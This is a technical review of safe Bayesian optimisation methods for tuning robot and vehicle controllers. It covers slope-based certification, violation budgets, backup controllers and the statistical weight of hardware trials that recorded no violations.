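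Tokmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system in which every step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by a constant $a$, which the engineer can adjust. After 1,000 steps, the remaining distance is 0.00004 times the original if $a = 0.99$, equal to it if $a = 1$, and about 21,000 times as large if $a = 1.01$. An engineer who has tried only values up to 0.99 has seen an almost flat function of $a$.

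The random functions cannot make up for this, because their behaviour away from the trials depends entirely on the centres and weights the engineer chooses. With the kernel used in the 2025 experiments, a Matérn kernel with smoothness 3/2 and length scale 0.1, a fall of 2 within a hundredth of a length scale requires a norm of at least 116. Random functions with a typical norm of 13 almost never have norms near that, and the neural network was trained on functions with norms of at most 30. The estimated $B$ would therefore rule out the cliff, and further trials on the gentle side would lower $B$ and make the error worse.

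The method handles steep unsafe regions by estimating a separate norm in each of the cubes mentioned above. If a cube lies entirely in a gentle region, a lower $B$ is valid there, and the search can move faster. But the cubes near the edge of the safe set matter most, and these may extend into a steep unsafe region while all their scores come from the safe side.

Tokmak and colleagues accept much of the objection. They write that drawing random functions imposes a prior on $f$, and that their setting is therefore essentially Bayesian. They reply that SafeOpt's fixed $B$ also restricts the function, and does so without using any data. This defence is reasonable if the function is about equally rough everywhere, because safe trials then contain information about its norm, and an estimate will usually be better than a guess. In one simulation, their algorithm also stayed safe with several wrong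 kernels, although no theorem covered those cases. But for a controller that becomes unstable at some unknown gain, the assumption of similar roughness is itself in doubt. The 2026 method can include jumps, but the engineer still has to decide beforehand how large and how common they are.

### Certifying inputs by slope alone

Fiedler and colleagues concluded that safety should not depend on $B$ in any form. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), keeps SafeOpt's rules for choosing among certified inputs but changes the certification. It uses two numbers: a Lipschitz constant $L$ for the true score and a limit $E$ on the size of the noise in any trial. The safe set is

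$$S_t = S_{t-1} \cup \{x : y_{t-1} - E - L\,|x - x_{t-1}| \ge h\}.$$

The original version of SafeOpt also uses a Lipschitz constant, but it starts from the lower confidence bound at each safe input, and that bound depends on the kernel and on $B$. LoSBO starts from the recorded score instead, so its certification doesn't use the Gaussian process.

The proof is by induction. The inputs in $S_0$ are safe by assumption. Suppose that every input in $S_{t-1}$ is safe, and that LoSBO adds $x$ after the trial at $x_{t-1}$. The true score at $x_{t-1}$ is at least $y_{t-1} - E$, because the noise cannot exceed $E$. Between $x_{t-1}$ and $x$ the score can fall by at most $L\,|x - x_{t-1}|$. Therefore

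$$f(x) \ \ge\ y_{t-1} - E - L\,|x - x_{t-1}| \ \ge\ h,$$

and $x$ is safe too. There is no $\delta$ in this argument. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, every trial in every run is safe.

Suppose a trial returns a score of 1, with $E = 0.1$, a threshold of $h = 0$ and $L = 3$. The true score there is at least 0.9, and with a slope of at most 3 it cannot fall below zero within a distance of 0.3. LoSBO therefore certifies every input within 0.3 of the trial as safe.

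If the true score falls at a slope of 6, it can reach zero at a distance of 0.15. The outer half of the certified interval on that side is then unsafe, and the score at the interval's edge can be as low as −0.9. The table gives the same calculation for other choices of $L$.

| Assumed $L$ | Certified radius | Lowest true score at the edge if the slope is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| 4.5 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
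| 6 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.075 | 0.45 |

Setting $L$ cautiously high slows the search. If scores stay at 1, moving the edge of the safe set by a distance of 1 takes at least 4 trials with $L = 3$ and at least 14 with $L = 12$. This is still much less severe than the effect of a high $B$ in SafeOpt, which can prevent the search from starting.

A wrong $L$ can also show up in the data. If two scores differ by more than $2E$ plus $L$ times the distance between their inputs, at least one of the assumptions is false. In the example, a trial at a distance of 0.1 would have a true score 0.6 lower, while the assumptions allow a recorded difference of at most 0.5, so the engineer might well notice the error before a crash. A cliff that begins further out gives no such warning. LoSBO does not run this check, and its safe set, like that of the original SafeOpt, never shrinks, even after a crash.

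Choosing the noise limit $E$ needs as much care as choosing $L$. Normal noise has no upper limit, so no finite $E$ is strictly correct. On the robot arm, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, an engineer might choose $E = 1$. A score then exceeds the true value by more than $E$ in 2.3 per cent of trials, and there is a 44 per cent chance of this happening at least once in 25 trials. When it does, the method certifies too wide an interval and never withdraws it, whatever the later scores are.

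Even when $E$ is correct, noise can push the recorded score below the threshold at an input whose true score is just above it, and the engineer may stop the machine unnecessarily. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling $E$ to avoid this. They also show that the proof works for noise limits that change with the input or over time, and for a curved rather than straight-line limit on how far the score can fall with distance.

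### LoSBO's performance in simulation

Fiedler and colleagues tested LoSBO in the same simulation as SafeOpt, with 20 trials per run. LoSBO had no violations in a million runs. Only 0.018 per cent of runs failed to start, and final performance averaged 90.90 per cent, compared with 82.45 per cent for SafeOpt with the correct norm.

The researchers took $L$ from the true function, as they had for SafeOpt, and set $E$ to twice the real noise limit. The theorem rules out violations when these values are correct, so the absence of violations doesn't show whether LoSBO is safe when an engineer has to guess $L$. The performance result is more informative, because LoSBO did better than SafeOpt even though SafeOpt was given the correct kernel, norm, noise level and slope.

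This is probably because LoSBO can use a narrow confidence band. In SafeOpt the multiplier $\beta$ has to be large enough to guarantee safety, but in LoSBO it affects only which certified input is tried next, and Fiedler and colleagues set it to 2. An engineer using LoSBO can change $\beta$ during a run, or refit the length scale by maximum likelihood, without affecting the safety guarantee. An infinite length scale, which was dangerous in SafeOpt, would lead only to poor choices within the safe set.

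Poor choices can still ruin the search. When the length scale was four times too long, LoSBO seemed to lose less performance than SafeOpt. Both algorithms did worse when it was five times too short. With the right length scale, using a squared exponential kernel on functions from a Matérn kernel made hardly any difference.

LoSBO is not guaranteed to find the best reachable input. SafeOpt's proof relies on using the same confidence band for certification and exploration, so that every reduction in uncertainty eventually enlarges the safe set. LoSBO uses the band only for exploration. If the model is overconfident, it may wrongly predict that no certified input could score high enough to enlarge the set, and the algorithm then never tries the inputs that would. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that such cases exist, although they did not encounter one in their experiments. They argue that an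 engineer who sees the search stall can raise $\beta$.

LoSBO also needs a grid, as SafeOpt does. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids this by dropping the expanders and maximisers. Its safe set is the union of the starting set and a ball of radius $(y - E - h)/L$ around each input tried. The algorithm searches each ball for the highest upper confidence bound, using an ordinary gradient method from several starting points, and tries the best input it finds. The safety proof is unchanged. GP-UCB explores less well within a safe set, but Fiedler and colleagues expect this to be a minor problem in many applications.

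### Finding a valid slope limit

An engineer can interpret $L$ far more easily than $B$, and control engineers have long worked with limits on slope. $L$ is also insensitive to details that do not matter for safety. The tiny ripple in an earlier example that gave the arm's score an additional norm of 46 would raise $L$ by less than 0.05.

For a continuous function, the proof only needs $L$ to bound the slope where the score is above the threshold, because the score must pass through the threshold to become unsafe. For an arm that fails gradually at first and then violently, $L$ only has to cover the gradual part. If the score jumps straight from good to unsafe, no finite $L$ is valid.

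Someone still has to supply $L$. Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating it from data for this purpose, because the trials that supply the data would already have to be safe. The circularity objection thus applies to an estimated $L$ as well as an estimated $B$. The slope can also change sharply between nearby settings. In the system that multiplies its distance from equilibrium by $a$ at each step, the slope of the remaining distance after 1,000 steps is 0.04 at $a = 0.99$ and 1,000 at $a = 1$. Tokmak and colleagues (2025) point out that $L$ and the noise limit are usually unknown too, and that estimating $L$ is about as hard as estimating the norm.

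*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* recommends deriving $L$ from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and leaves practitioners to judge in each case whether the result is reliable. A simulated crash does no damage, so the engineer can measure the slope right up to the point of instability. The measured value is useful only if the simulation includes whatever makes the real machine unstable. If a robot arm starts to swing because of a delay in its motor electronics, a simulation without that delay may show a gentle slope at gains that would wreck the real arm.

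## Limiting the number of failures and the damage they do

SafeOpt and LoSBO aim for no violations, and each needs a correct assumption about untested inputs. Some machines can survive a few failures. Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, tuned backflips on a small quadcopter, where a crashed trial took a median of 75 seconds and a successful one took 25. On such a machine, the engineer can set a limit on the number of violations and enforce it without assuming anything about the shape of the function.

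### Widening the band after a failure

Online conformal prediction adjusts the width of an interval according to how often the interval has failed so far. Zhang and colleagues combined it with SafeOpt in an algorithm called Safe-BOCP. The engineer chooses the number of trials $T$ and a target violation rate $\alpha$. If each trial shows without noise whether it was safe, one round goes as follows:

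1. Run the trial. Set $e_t = 1$ if it was a violation and $e_t = 0$ if it was safe.
2. Update a running excess, $A_{t+1} = A_t + \eta\,(e_t - r)$.
3. Convert the excess into a confidence multiplier,
$$\beta_{t+1} = \Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{1 + \min\{\max\{A_{t+1}, 0\}, 1\}}{2}\right).$$
4. Choose the next trial with SafeOpt, using this multiplier.

Here $\eta$ is a step size and $r$ is an allowance per trial, slightly below $\alpha$. A violation raises the excess by $\eta(1-r)$ and widens the band, while a safe trial lowers the excess by $\eta r$ and narrows the band. When the excess reaches 1, the multiplier is infinite and SafeOpt can choose only from the safe starting set $S_0$.

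A violation is therefore possible only while the excess is below 1, so the excess always stays below $1 + \eta(1-r)$. If $V$ is the number of violations in the run, adding up the updates gives

$$V = rT + \frac{A_{T+1} - A_1}{\eta} < r(T-1) + 1 + \frac{1-A_1}{\eta}.$$

Zhang and colleagues choose $r$ so that the right-hand side equals $\alpha T$. Their argument doesn't use the kernel or the norm bound $B$, so a wrong prior can change which trials fail but cannot raise the number of failures above the limit. The argument does need a safe starting set, reliable detection of failures and a machine that can keep running after each failure. It also needs a positive $r$, so the target has to permit more than one violation. With 50 trials and a target of 1 per cent, a single violation already exceeds the target, although the theorem nominally covers any target above zero.

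The multiplier can be 0, in which case SafeOpt certifies every input whose predicted mean meets the threshold. With 50 trials, a 10 per cent target, $\eta = 2$ and a starting excess of 0, the allowance $r$ is 7.1 per cent and the multiplier starts at 0. On the robot arm, after one good trial at gain 1, the predicted mean is above −1 at every gain, so the next trial goes to the most uncertain gain, 5, and the arm crashes. The excess jumps to 1.86, which restricts the next seven trials to gain 1. The multiplier is then about 1.5 and falls to 0 within six more safe trials.

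Safe trials lower the excess, which delays the response to later crashes. After 42 safe trials in a row, the excess is −6. Three crashes in a row would then leave the multiplier at 0, and only a fourth would return the search to the starting set. The engineer can start with a higher excess, such as 0.95, which gives a first multiplier of 1.96, but the multiplier still falls to 0 after six safe trials.

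A 10 per cent target over 50 trials permits five violations and does not limit how bad each one is. The rule also reacts only after a failure, so its guarantee on the remaining trials is of no use if the first crash breaks the arm.

Noise can make an unsafe trial look safe, so a second version of Safe-BOCP counts a trial as a failure unless its score clears the threshold by a margin. Setting the margin requires a bound on how often the noise exceeds a given size. The margin is then large enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it counts every real violation as a failure. For the arm, with 50 trials and $\delta = 0.1$, the margin is 1.43, so any score below 0.43 counts as a failure. At gain 1, where the true score is 1, noise alone pushes the score below 0.43 in 13 per cent of trials. That is more than the allowance of 7.1 per cent, so once the search has fallen back to gain 1,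 it will probably stay there.

### Safe-BOCP and SafeOpt with a wrong model

Zhang and colleagues compared the two algorithms in simulation on functions of one input. Their wrong model had a length scale of 2.7 instead of 0.9. They measured performance as the true score of the final choice, relative to the best safe score.

The clearest comparison used 20 noise-free trials and a target of at most 10 per cent violations. With the right kernel and a large enough $B$, SafeOpt had no violations and reached a performance of about 83 per cent, compared with 84.5 per cent for Safe-BOCP. When $B$ was too low or the length scale too long, more than 10 per cent of SafeOpt's trials were violations. Safe-BOCP stayed below 10 per cent in every case. With the long length scale, its performance rose to about 87.5 per cent, probably because a smoother model allows more of the range to be certified as safe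 at once. SafeOpt performed better still, but only by exceeding the 10 per cent limit.

In a longer test of 50 trials, with the same wrong length scale and a target violation rate of 30 per cent, SafeOpt's violation rate was above the target for much of the run. Its performance levelled off at 94.5 per cent, below Safe-BOCP's 97.5 per cent.

A large $B$ did not make up for the wrong kernel. In a test with noisy scores, SafeOpt used a $B$ ten times the true norm. With the long length scale, it still had violations in too many runs except under strong noise, which widens SafeOpt's band. The test was stricter for SafeOpt because a single violation counted as a failed run, while Safe-BOCP was allowed two in 25 trials.

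The results were similar on a simulated chemical reactor and in film recommendation, where a violation meant recommending a film the user had rated below 4 out of 5. None of these tests involved a physical machine.

### Safety relative to an unobserved baseline

Sometimes a trial counts as safe if it goes no worse than the present method would have. Nobody can observe how the present method would have done, because only one method runs at a time. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, July 2026) extends Safe-BOCP to this problem. Its main example is a new blood-pressure drug that should work about as well as the standard treatment. An engineer who tunes a drone outdoors has a similar problem, because the old and new controllers never fly in exactly the same wind.

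The algorithm trains a predictor on part of the past data from the baseline, then measures the predictor's errors on the rest. It adds a high quantile of these errors to each new prediction. The sum is an upper bound on the baseline outcome that is too low with probability at most $\epsilon$. A trial passes if its outcome is at least this bound minus a tolerance that the engineer chooses.

Since the bound can be wrong, some violations go unnoticed. Avery and colleagues allow for these by lowering the target rate from $\alpha$ to

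$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha - \epsilon}{1-\epsilon}.$$

With $\alpha = 5$ per cent and $\epsilon = 1$ per cent, the new target is about 4 per cent. With four estimated baselines, each with the same $\epsilon$, the target drops to about 1 per cent, which allows very few violations.

This version again requires a statistical assumption, that the past and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, or that the engineer knows how to reweight them. Gears that wear out during the run would break this assumption. The theorem also bounds the violation probability of each trial by $\alpha$. This step looks doubtful because the result it builds on limits only the average over a run.

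In tests on the reactor simulator and on film ratings, violations stayed below the target, and few of the suspected violations were real. With a small tolerance, the search often fell back on the baseline. Avery and colleagues warn that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk applications, such as medicine.

### Learning from crashes

When a robot falls or an operator stops a trial, the engineer often gets no score and learns only that the trial failed. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (Marco, Baumann and colleagues, 2020) presents a Gaussian process model that can learn from such crashes without assigning them a fixed penalty score. The model uses the measured value of the safety function after a successful trial, and only the fact that the value lies beyond the threshold after a crash. If nobody knows the threshold, the program estimates it together with the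 model's other settings.

A single crash label can greatly change the predicted risk at nearby gains. Suppose the arm completes one good trial at gain 1, then crashes at gain 2.25 without returning a score. With the threshold of −1, the modelled chance of a crash rises from 9 to 94 per cent at gain 2.5 and from 4 to about 55 per cent at gain 2. These figures depend on the length scale. If it is too long, one crash can rule out good gains some distance away, and if it is too short, the arm has to crash more times before the model identifies the whole dangerous region.

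Stenger and colleagues describe two alternatives. One adds virtual data points with pessimistic predicted scores, which requires no change to the rule that picks the next trial. The other trains a separate classifier to predict crashes, whose settings must also be chosen.

All of these models make repeated crashes less likely without limiting their number. *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures* (Marco, von Rohr and colleagues, 2020) sets a limit, such as three failures in 25 trials. Its example is an industrial drill, where a few settings may break drill bits before the search finds a faster setting. The algorithm adjusts how much risk it accepts according to how many more failures are allowed and how many trials remain. It explores the safe regions it has found, and takes risks elsewhere when searching these regions further is unlikely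 to help much. It does not need a safe starting point.

Zhang and colleagues point out that this algorithm has no formal safety guarantee. An engineer who has one safe controller can add a guarantee by running only that controller once the budget is used up. Like Safe-BOCP, this rule limits the number of failures regardless of the prior.

People can often judge a robot's behaviour more easily than they can define a score for it. In preferential Bayesian optimisation, a person watches two trials and picks the better one. CrashPBO, developed by Menn and colleagues, also lets the person report crashes. It records each crash as worse than every successful trial, so 12 successes and 3 crashes give 36 comparisons. The person may also report a trial as a crash because it looked too aggressive, even if nothing broke.

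In simulations where about half of the range caused crashes, CrashPBO reduced the proportion of crashed trials from 30 to 11 per cent, a fall of 63 per cent, when the person compared each new trial with the best one so far. When the person compared two new trials each time, the proportion fell only from 18 to 12 per cent. The 63 per cent fall was therefore so large largely because the ordinary method crashed more often with the first kind of comparison.

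SafeOpt, with $\beta = 2$, had few crashes in these simulations when its model was correct, but performed no better than random search. On standard test functions, where its settings came from rules of thumb, it crashed slightly more often than CrashPBO. A real pendulum failed to swing up 4 times in one 20-trial run with crash feedback, compared with 8 times in one 20-trial run without it.

### Switching to a safe controller during a trial

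A trial on a robot usually lasts several seconds, which gives a computer time to intervene before anything breaks. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, use this to test controllers that SafeOpt could not certify. Their algorithm monitors the machine's state, meaning the positions and velocities that determine how it will move next. It has three stages:

1. Run SafeOpt on the controller settings, always starting the machine from the same state.
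2. Find other states from which the known controllers are also safe.
3. Try uncertified controllers. If the state comes close to the border of the region that has a safe backup, switch to the backup.

The third stage can find good settings that SafeOpt misses because they lie beyond a range of dangerous ones. The second stage needs many trials. It took 100 on a rotary pendulum, though the pole never fell. Constrained expected improvement found a similar controller in two runs, one with 28 trials and 10 failures and the other with 18 trials and 7 failures.

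The second stage also becomes impractical when the state has more than about three variables. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces it with a record of the states the machine passes through during safe trials. If a controller $a_s$ brought the machine safely from state $x_s$ to the end of a trial, it should do so again from that state. Each safe trial therefore supplies many backups without extra trials.

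At every check, GoSafeOpt continues with the untested controller only if at least one recorded pair $(a_s, x_s)$ satisfies

$$\ell(a_s) \ \ge\ L_x\left(\|x - x_s\| + \Xi\right)$$

for every safety requirement. Here $x$ is the present state and $\ell(a_s)$ is the lower confidence bound on the backup's safety margin. $L_x$ limits how fast that margin can change with the state, and $\Xi$ is the farthest the state can move before the next measurement. If no pair passes, GoSafeOpt switches to the backup with the largest remaining margin, $\ell(a_s) - L_x\|x - x_s\|$.

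Suppose a robot must keep its hand away from a wall, and consider only the hand's position. A backup has a margin of 6 cm, $L_x = 2$ and $\Xi = 1$ cm. The untested controller may continue while the hand is within 2 cm of the recorded state. By the next measurement the hand may be 3 cm away, where the backup's guaranteed margin is 6 − 2 × 3 = 0 cm. If the true $L_x$ is 4, that margin is 6 − 4 × 3 = −6 cm, and the hand may hit the wall even though the robot switched to the backup on time.

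The mechanism assumes that the measurements include everything that affects the machine's future motion. If they omit a motor delay or the gearbox's temperature, a backup can fail from a state where it worked before. The sensors must also be fast enough for the assumed $\Xi$. Finally, the requirement must depend only on the worst moment of a trial, as a minimum distance to an obstacle does. A limit on total heat or energy does not work, because the first controller may have used up most of the allowance before the switch.

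Both algorithms also need SafeOpt's assumptions about the kernel and a known norm bound, since $\ell(a_s)$ comes from the Gaussian process. They depend on these assumptions less than SafeOpt does in one respect, because each backup controller has already run safely on the machine. But GoSafeOpt applies the switching rule only while it tries uncertified controllers. Its other trials are ordinary SafeOpt steps without a backup, and in one simulation these steps caused all of its few violations. Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are hard to verify in practice. They used a simulator to choose ranges for the algorithm's settings before running it on a real robot arm.

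### Speed limits, emergency stops and tethers

Physical protection works without a statistical model. A speed limit reduces the energy of a collision, which is proportional to the square of the speed. The limit also leaves more time for an emergency stop. An arm that moves at 1 m/s, reacts after 0.1 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² travels another 20 cm before it stops, compared with 7.5 cm at half the speed. A tether can keep a drone from reaching the floor or a wall.

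Emergency stops, tethers and speed limits can each fail. An emergency stop that cuts the power makes a flying drone fall, and an arm without brakes may drop onto the bench. A stop that runs on the same computer as the controller may freeze when the controller does. A tether can get caught in a propeller, and its weight and pull change how the drone flies, so the settings that work best with the tether may work poorly without it. A speed limit can hide an oscillation that would appear at full speed, so the engineer has to treat the final controller as untested when removing the limit.

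The engineer can test these devices before the search begins, for instance by pressing the stop button while the arm moves at full speed in free space. No comparable test exists for a prior, because its errors matter most at gains nobody has tried.

Physical limits also affect the data. An emergency stop ends the trial early and often leaves no score, so the optimiser needs a way to handle crashes, or it may keep returning to settings that trigger the stop. Repeated stops can also cause damage. Menn and colleagues tuned controllers for a pendulum with a mechanical guard against swinging too far. Every impact with the guard adds wear, so the person judging the trials also marked down controllers that came too close to it.

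## What trials on real machines have shown

Of the 110 hardware papers that Stenger and colleagues reviewed, 16 used safe exploration. In six of these, researchers tuned laboratory demonstrators such as quadrotors and pendulums. In another five, they tuned industrial equipment, including a free-electron laser and motion systems for the semiconductor industry. The other five involved two walking robots, a soft gripper, a hockey-playing robot and a full-size racecar. The count is incomplete because it leaves out safe searches on a robot arm and a passenger car. Many of the studies included only a few dozen trials on one machine.

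### Quadrotor flights

Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned two gains on their quadrotor in 30 flights, starting from a controller that was stable but performed poorly. They used a Matérn kernel with smoothness 3/2, a length scale of 0.05 and $\beta = 2$, all fixed before the first flight. They counted a flight as unsafe if the controller did significantly worse than the starting one, and no flight was unsafe. They tracked the quadrotor with an overhead camera system but mention no net, tether or backup controller.

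Anyone copying these settings would find two published values for the prior standard deviation, which differ by a factor of 20. The original paper sets it to 5 per cent of the starting controller's cost. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, which describes the same 30 flights, sets it to 5 per cent of that controller's performance score. The score is the difference between a controller's cost and 95 per cent of the starting cost, so the starting controller's score is a twentieth of its cost.

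The follow-up also tuned a second controller with two settings, a time constant and a damping ratio. In one run, safety was again judged only by performance, measured this time by how closely the quadrotor kept to its target position. A low time constant makes the vehicle move aggressively, which improves this score but also amplifies measurement noise. The search moved towards low time constants, and the researchers stopped it after a "serious crash". A better kernel would probably not have prevented this, because the score could stay above its threshold while the flight became dangerous.

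The researchers then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the quadrotor's angular velocity, modelled by its own Gaussian process. The search moved towards higher damping ratios instead of ever lower time constants, and it stayed within the limits. The angular velocity model was conservative. The one-metre manoeuvre is hard to fly below 0.4 radians per second, so the safety margin was usually less than 0.1, while the model assumed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Even if every flight at one setting gave a margin of exactly 0.1, the lower confidence bound on the margin with $\beta = 2$ would rise above zero only after the fifth flight.

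With similar settings and an additional limit of 0.2 metres on the average tracking error, the quadrotor then learned to fly a circle at 1 metre per second, again without violations. The researchers added speed as an input to the model to predict from the slow flights which settings would be safe at higher speeds, and reached 1.8 metres per second. They do not report how many flights the second controller needed in any of these runs.

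### Violations on a racecar

In 2019, Wischnewski, Betz and Lohmann used safe Bayesian optimisation on a full-size autonomous racecar to find the shortest lap time that its existing controller could achieve. They tuned a single factor, which scales the maximum accelerations that the car's trajectory planner may demand. Cornering speed rises with the square root of the permitted sideways acceleration, so raising the factor by 10 per cent makes the car about 5 per cent faster in corners. If the factor is too high, the tyres or the controller can no longer keep the car on its planned path.

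The study's abstract reports "reliable and safe operation", but later papers cite the study as an example of safety violations. Both can be true, because the abstract claims safety only for simulations of different vehicle set-ups. For the real car, it says only that the algorithm worked successfully. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) states that the racecar study reported some violations, and Stenger and colleagues attribute them to misspecified Gaussian process hyperparameters. Neither paper says how many violations there were, how large they were, or whether they happened on the track or in simulation. Neither mentions a crash, and a violation may only mean that the car exceeded a limit set with some margin.

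According to Stenger and colleagues, the racecar experiment used $\beta = 2$ and a Matérn kernel with smoothness 3/2, short length scales and fixed hyperparameters. These settings were not unusually bold, since essentially the same ones had produced 30 quadrotor flights without a violation. But whether a length scale is short enough depends on the machine. A car may respond gradually to a higher acceleration limit until its tyres approach their grip limit, and then deteriorate quickly. A length scale that suits the gradual part would then be too long near the grip limit.

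Wrong hyperparameters are a plausible explanation for the racecar's violations, but its multiplier $\beta$ could also have been too small, even if its other settings were right. In simulations by Fiedler and colleagues, SafeOpt with $\beta = 2$ had violations in about 4 per cent of runs even with the correct kernel, length scale and noise level.

Stenger and colleagues say that many later studies kept their hyperparameters fixed because of such violations. This avoids the problem seen in two applications cited by Menn and colleagues, where refitting the hyperparameters during a SafeOpt run led to violations. But a fixed value can be wrong from the start, as may have happened with the racecar.

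### A robot arm and a pendulum

The GoSafeOpt algorithm, which can switch to a backup controller during a trial, tuned a seven-joint Franka Emika Panda arm that had to follow a path near a wall. It adjusted three parameters that scaled the arm's stiffness in three directions, from 0 to 1.2 times the manufacturer's reference values, starting at 0.6 for each. In three runs of 50 trials each, the arm never hit the wall. The final settings were stiffer than the manufacturer's in two directions, and the arm tracked the path better.

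GoSafeOpt's backup was active during the more exploratory part of the search. The arm measured its state 250 times a second and checked 100 times a second whether a recorded backup could still take over. At least once, an untested controller drove the arm towards the wall and the backup steered it away. A comparison version of SafeOpt, which had no backup, also completed three runs without a violation, so the trial showed that GoSafeOpt found better controllers but not that it was safer.

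The 150 trials also exclude some preparation. The researchers used a simulator to find ranges for the kernel settings, $\beta$ and the distance at which the backup takes over. They then fixed $\beta$ and adjusted the rest in controlled experiments on the arm itself. An engineer with a new machine would have to do similar work before starting the search, and the experiments on the machine carry their own risk.

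PACSBO, which estimates the RKHS norm from data instead of requiring a bound in advance, tuned two entries of the gain matrix that keeps a rotary pendulum upright. The safety measure was the pendulum's angle from the vertical. In 15 samples, the algorithm explored part of the range without a failure. The researchers still had to choose the kernel, a length scale of 0.1 and the distribution of the random functions used to estimate the norm. In a simulated example, these functions had norms of up to about 10, but nobody knows the true norm for the pendulum.

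### Steering a passenger car

Menn and colleagues tuned the steering controller of an Opel Astra on a closed test track. Each trial was one lap, driven at about 55 km/h on the straights. They used a version of LoSBO that handles several safety requirements and certifies a setting only if it passes the slope test for each one. This was the first use of a LoSBO-type algorithm on a real machine.

The car had to meet two requirements. It had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path, and its turning rate had to stay below 0.2 radians per second after a simulated disturbance on a straight. To imitate a gust of wind or a sudden steering movement, the computer added a false 1-metre position error, which tested stability without first pushing the car off its path. In simulation, some settings followed the corners closely but made the car oscillate on the straight, so a limit on path error alone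 would not have ruled them out.

The first search tuned one parameter in 15 laps, and its best controller scored 70 per cent better than the original. The second started from settings found in the first, tuned three parameters in 13 laps and improved the score by another 28 per cent. Neither search had a violation. A copilot could inspect plots of the results as they came in.

The slope limits came from expert knowledge and simulation. With each parameter scaled to run from 0 to 1, the limit for the path error was 4 in the first search and 10 in the second. Suppose the largest path error in a lap is 0.5 metres, which leaves a margin of 1.5 metres, and the noise limit is 0.1 metres, as in the simulations. For the path-error requirement, that lap certifies settings up to 0.35 away from its own in the first search, but only 0.14 away in the second.

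Menn and colleagues used a slope limit for the turning rate of 3 in simulation and 1.5 on the car. Halving the limit doubles the distance that a lap certifies. They do not explain the change. The lower value may well have been correct for the car, but two searches without violations are weak evidence for it.

A communication fault also sent some false measurements to the optimiser during the tests. Menn and colleagues conclude that the method was robust to them. However, the safety proof requires every measurement error to stay within the noise limit, so it no longer applies if any of the false measurements had a larger error. A reading that is falsely good can lead the method to classify a dangerous setting as safe.

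The simulations could not show whether the slope-based method was safer than SafeOpt, because neither method had a violation in 100 searches with each method for one, two and three parameters. SafeOpt may have avoided violations because its settings happened to suit this car.

### What a clean record proves

If every trial has the same probability $p$ of a violation, independently of the others, then $n$ trials are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

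$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If n independent trials produce no violations, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the violation rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Thirty trials without a violation are therefore compatible with a violation rate of nearly 10 per cent. If the true rate were 5 per cent, 21 per cent of 30-trial experiments would still have no violations.

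| Machine | Parameters | Trials | Violations | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, first controller | 2 | 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| Robot arm, GoSafeOpt | 3 | 150 | 0 | 2.0% |
| Rotary pendulum, PACSBO | 2 | 15 | 0 | 18% |
| Opel Astra, first search | 1 | 15 | 0 | 18% |
| Opel Astra, second search | 3 | 13 | 0 | 21% |

An engineer needs 299 clean trials to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. This is feasible on some machines. That many five-second flights would take 25 minutes in the air, plus the time between flights, and that many two-minute laps would take about ten hours of driving. A limit of 0.1 per cent would require 2,995 trials.

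SafeOpt's guarantee is much harder to test, because its failure probability $\delta$ applies to a whole run. The 30 quadrotor flights made up one run, and the robot arm's 150 trials made up three runs. Three runs without a violation give an upper limit of 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, on the probability that a run contains a violation. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take 299 runs without a violation, or about 9,000 flights at 30 per run.

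An unsafe method can easily look safe in a few trials. On a machine that resembled the worst function in Fiedler and colleagues' simulations, SafeOpt with $\beta = 2$ would have a 71 per cent chance of completing its first run without a safety violation, and a 36 per cent chance of completing three such runs in a row.

Small samples also make it hard to compare methods that allow failures. In the pendulum trials of CrashPBO, 4 of 20 trials failed with crash feedback and 8 of 20 failed without it. If the feedback had no effect and the trials were independent, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 30 per cent of the time.

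### Related trials and missing failures

Trials within one run are not independent, so even the limits in the table are too optimistic. A safe search stays close to settings that have already worked. The quadrotor's flights clustered around the starting gains and the best gains, where the risk was probably low. If 20 of the 30 flights tested almost nothing new, the other 10 would give an upper limit of 26 per cent on the violation rate at new settings.

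All the trials in a run also share the same prior and the same machine. If the length scale happens to suit one quadrotor, another hundred flights on it will provide little evidence that it is safe for a heavier model with a different motor delay. An engineer would learn more from ten runs on ten different machines, as long as the rule for choosing the settings stayed the same.

Published trials may understate how often safety violations occur, because researchers may abandon a project after breaking a robot, or change the settings and report only the next run. Suppose 20 groups each run 30 independent trials with a true violation rate of 5 per cent. On average, about four of the groups will have no violations. If only those four publish, a reader who pools their 120 trials will calculate a 95 per cent upper confidence limit of about 2.5 per cent, half the true rate.

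Nobody knows how often failures in safe Bayesian optimisation go unpublished. Some researchers do report them, as the quadrotor crash and the racecar violations show. But a review of published papers cannot count unpublished failures, and Stenger and colleagues' literature search concentrated on leading journals and conferences. The final result may also leave out violations that occurred in preliminary hardware trials, while engineers were adjusting the settings.

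### Choosing the settings before the first trial

Stenger and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to show, in an application beyond laboratory demonstrators, how to determine the Gaussian process hyperparameters and $\beta$ before optimisation starts. Safe methods have already run on industrial equipment, but engineers still lack a proven way to choose these settings that they could reuse on other machines.

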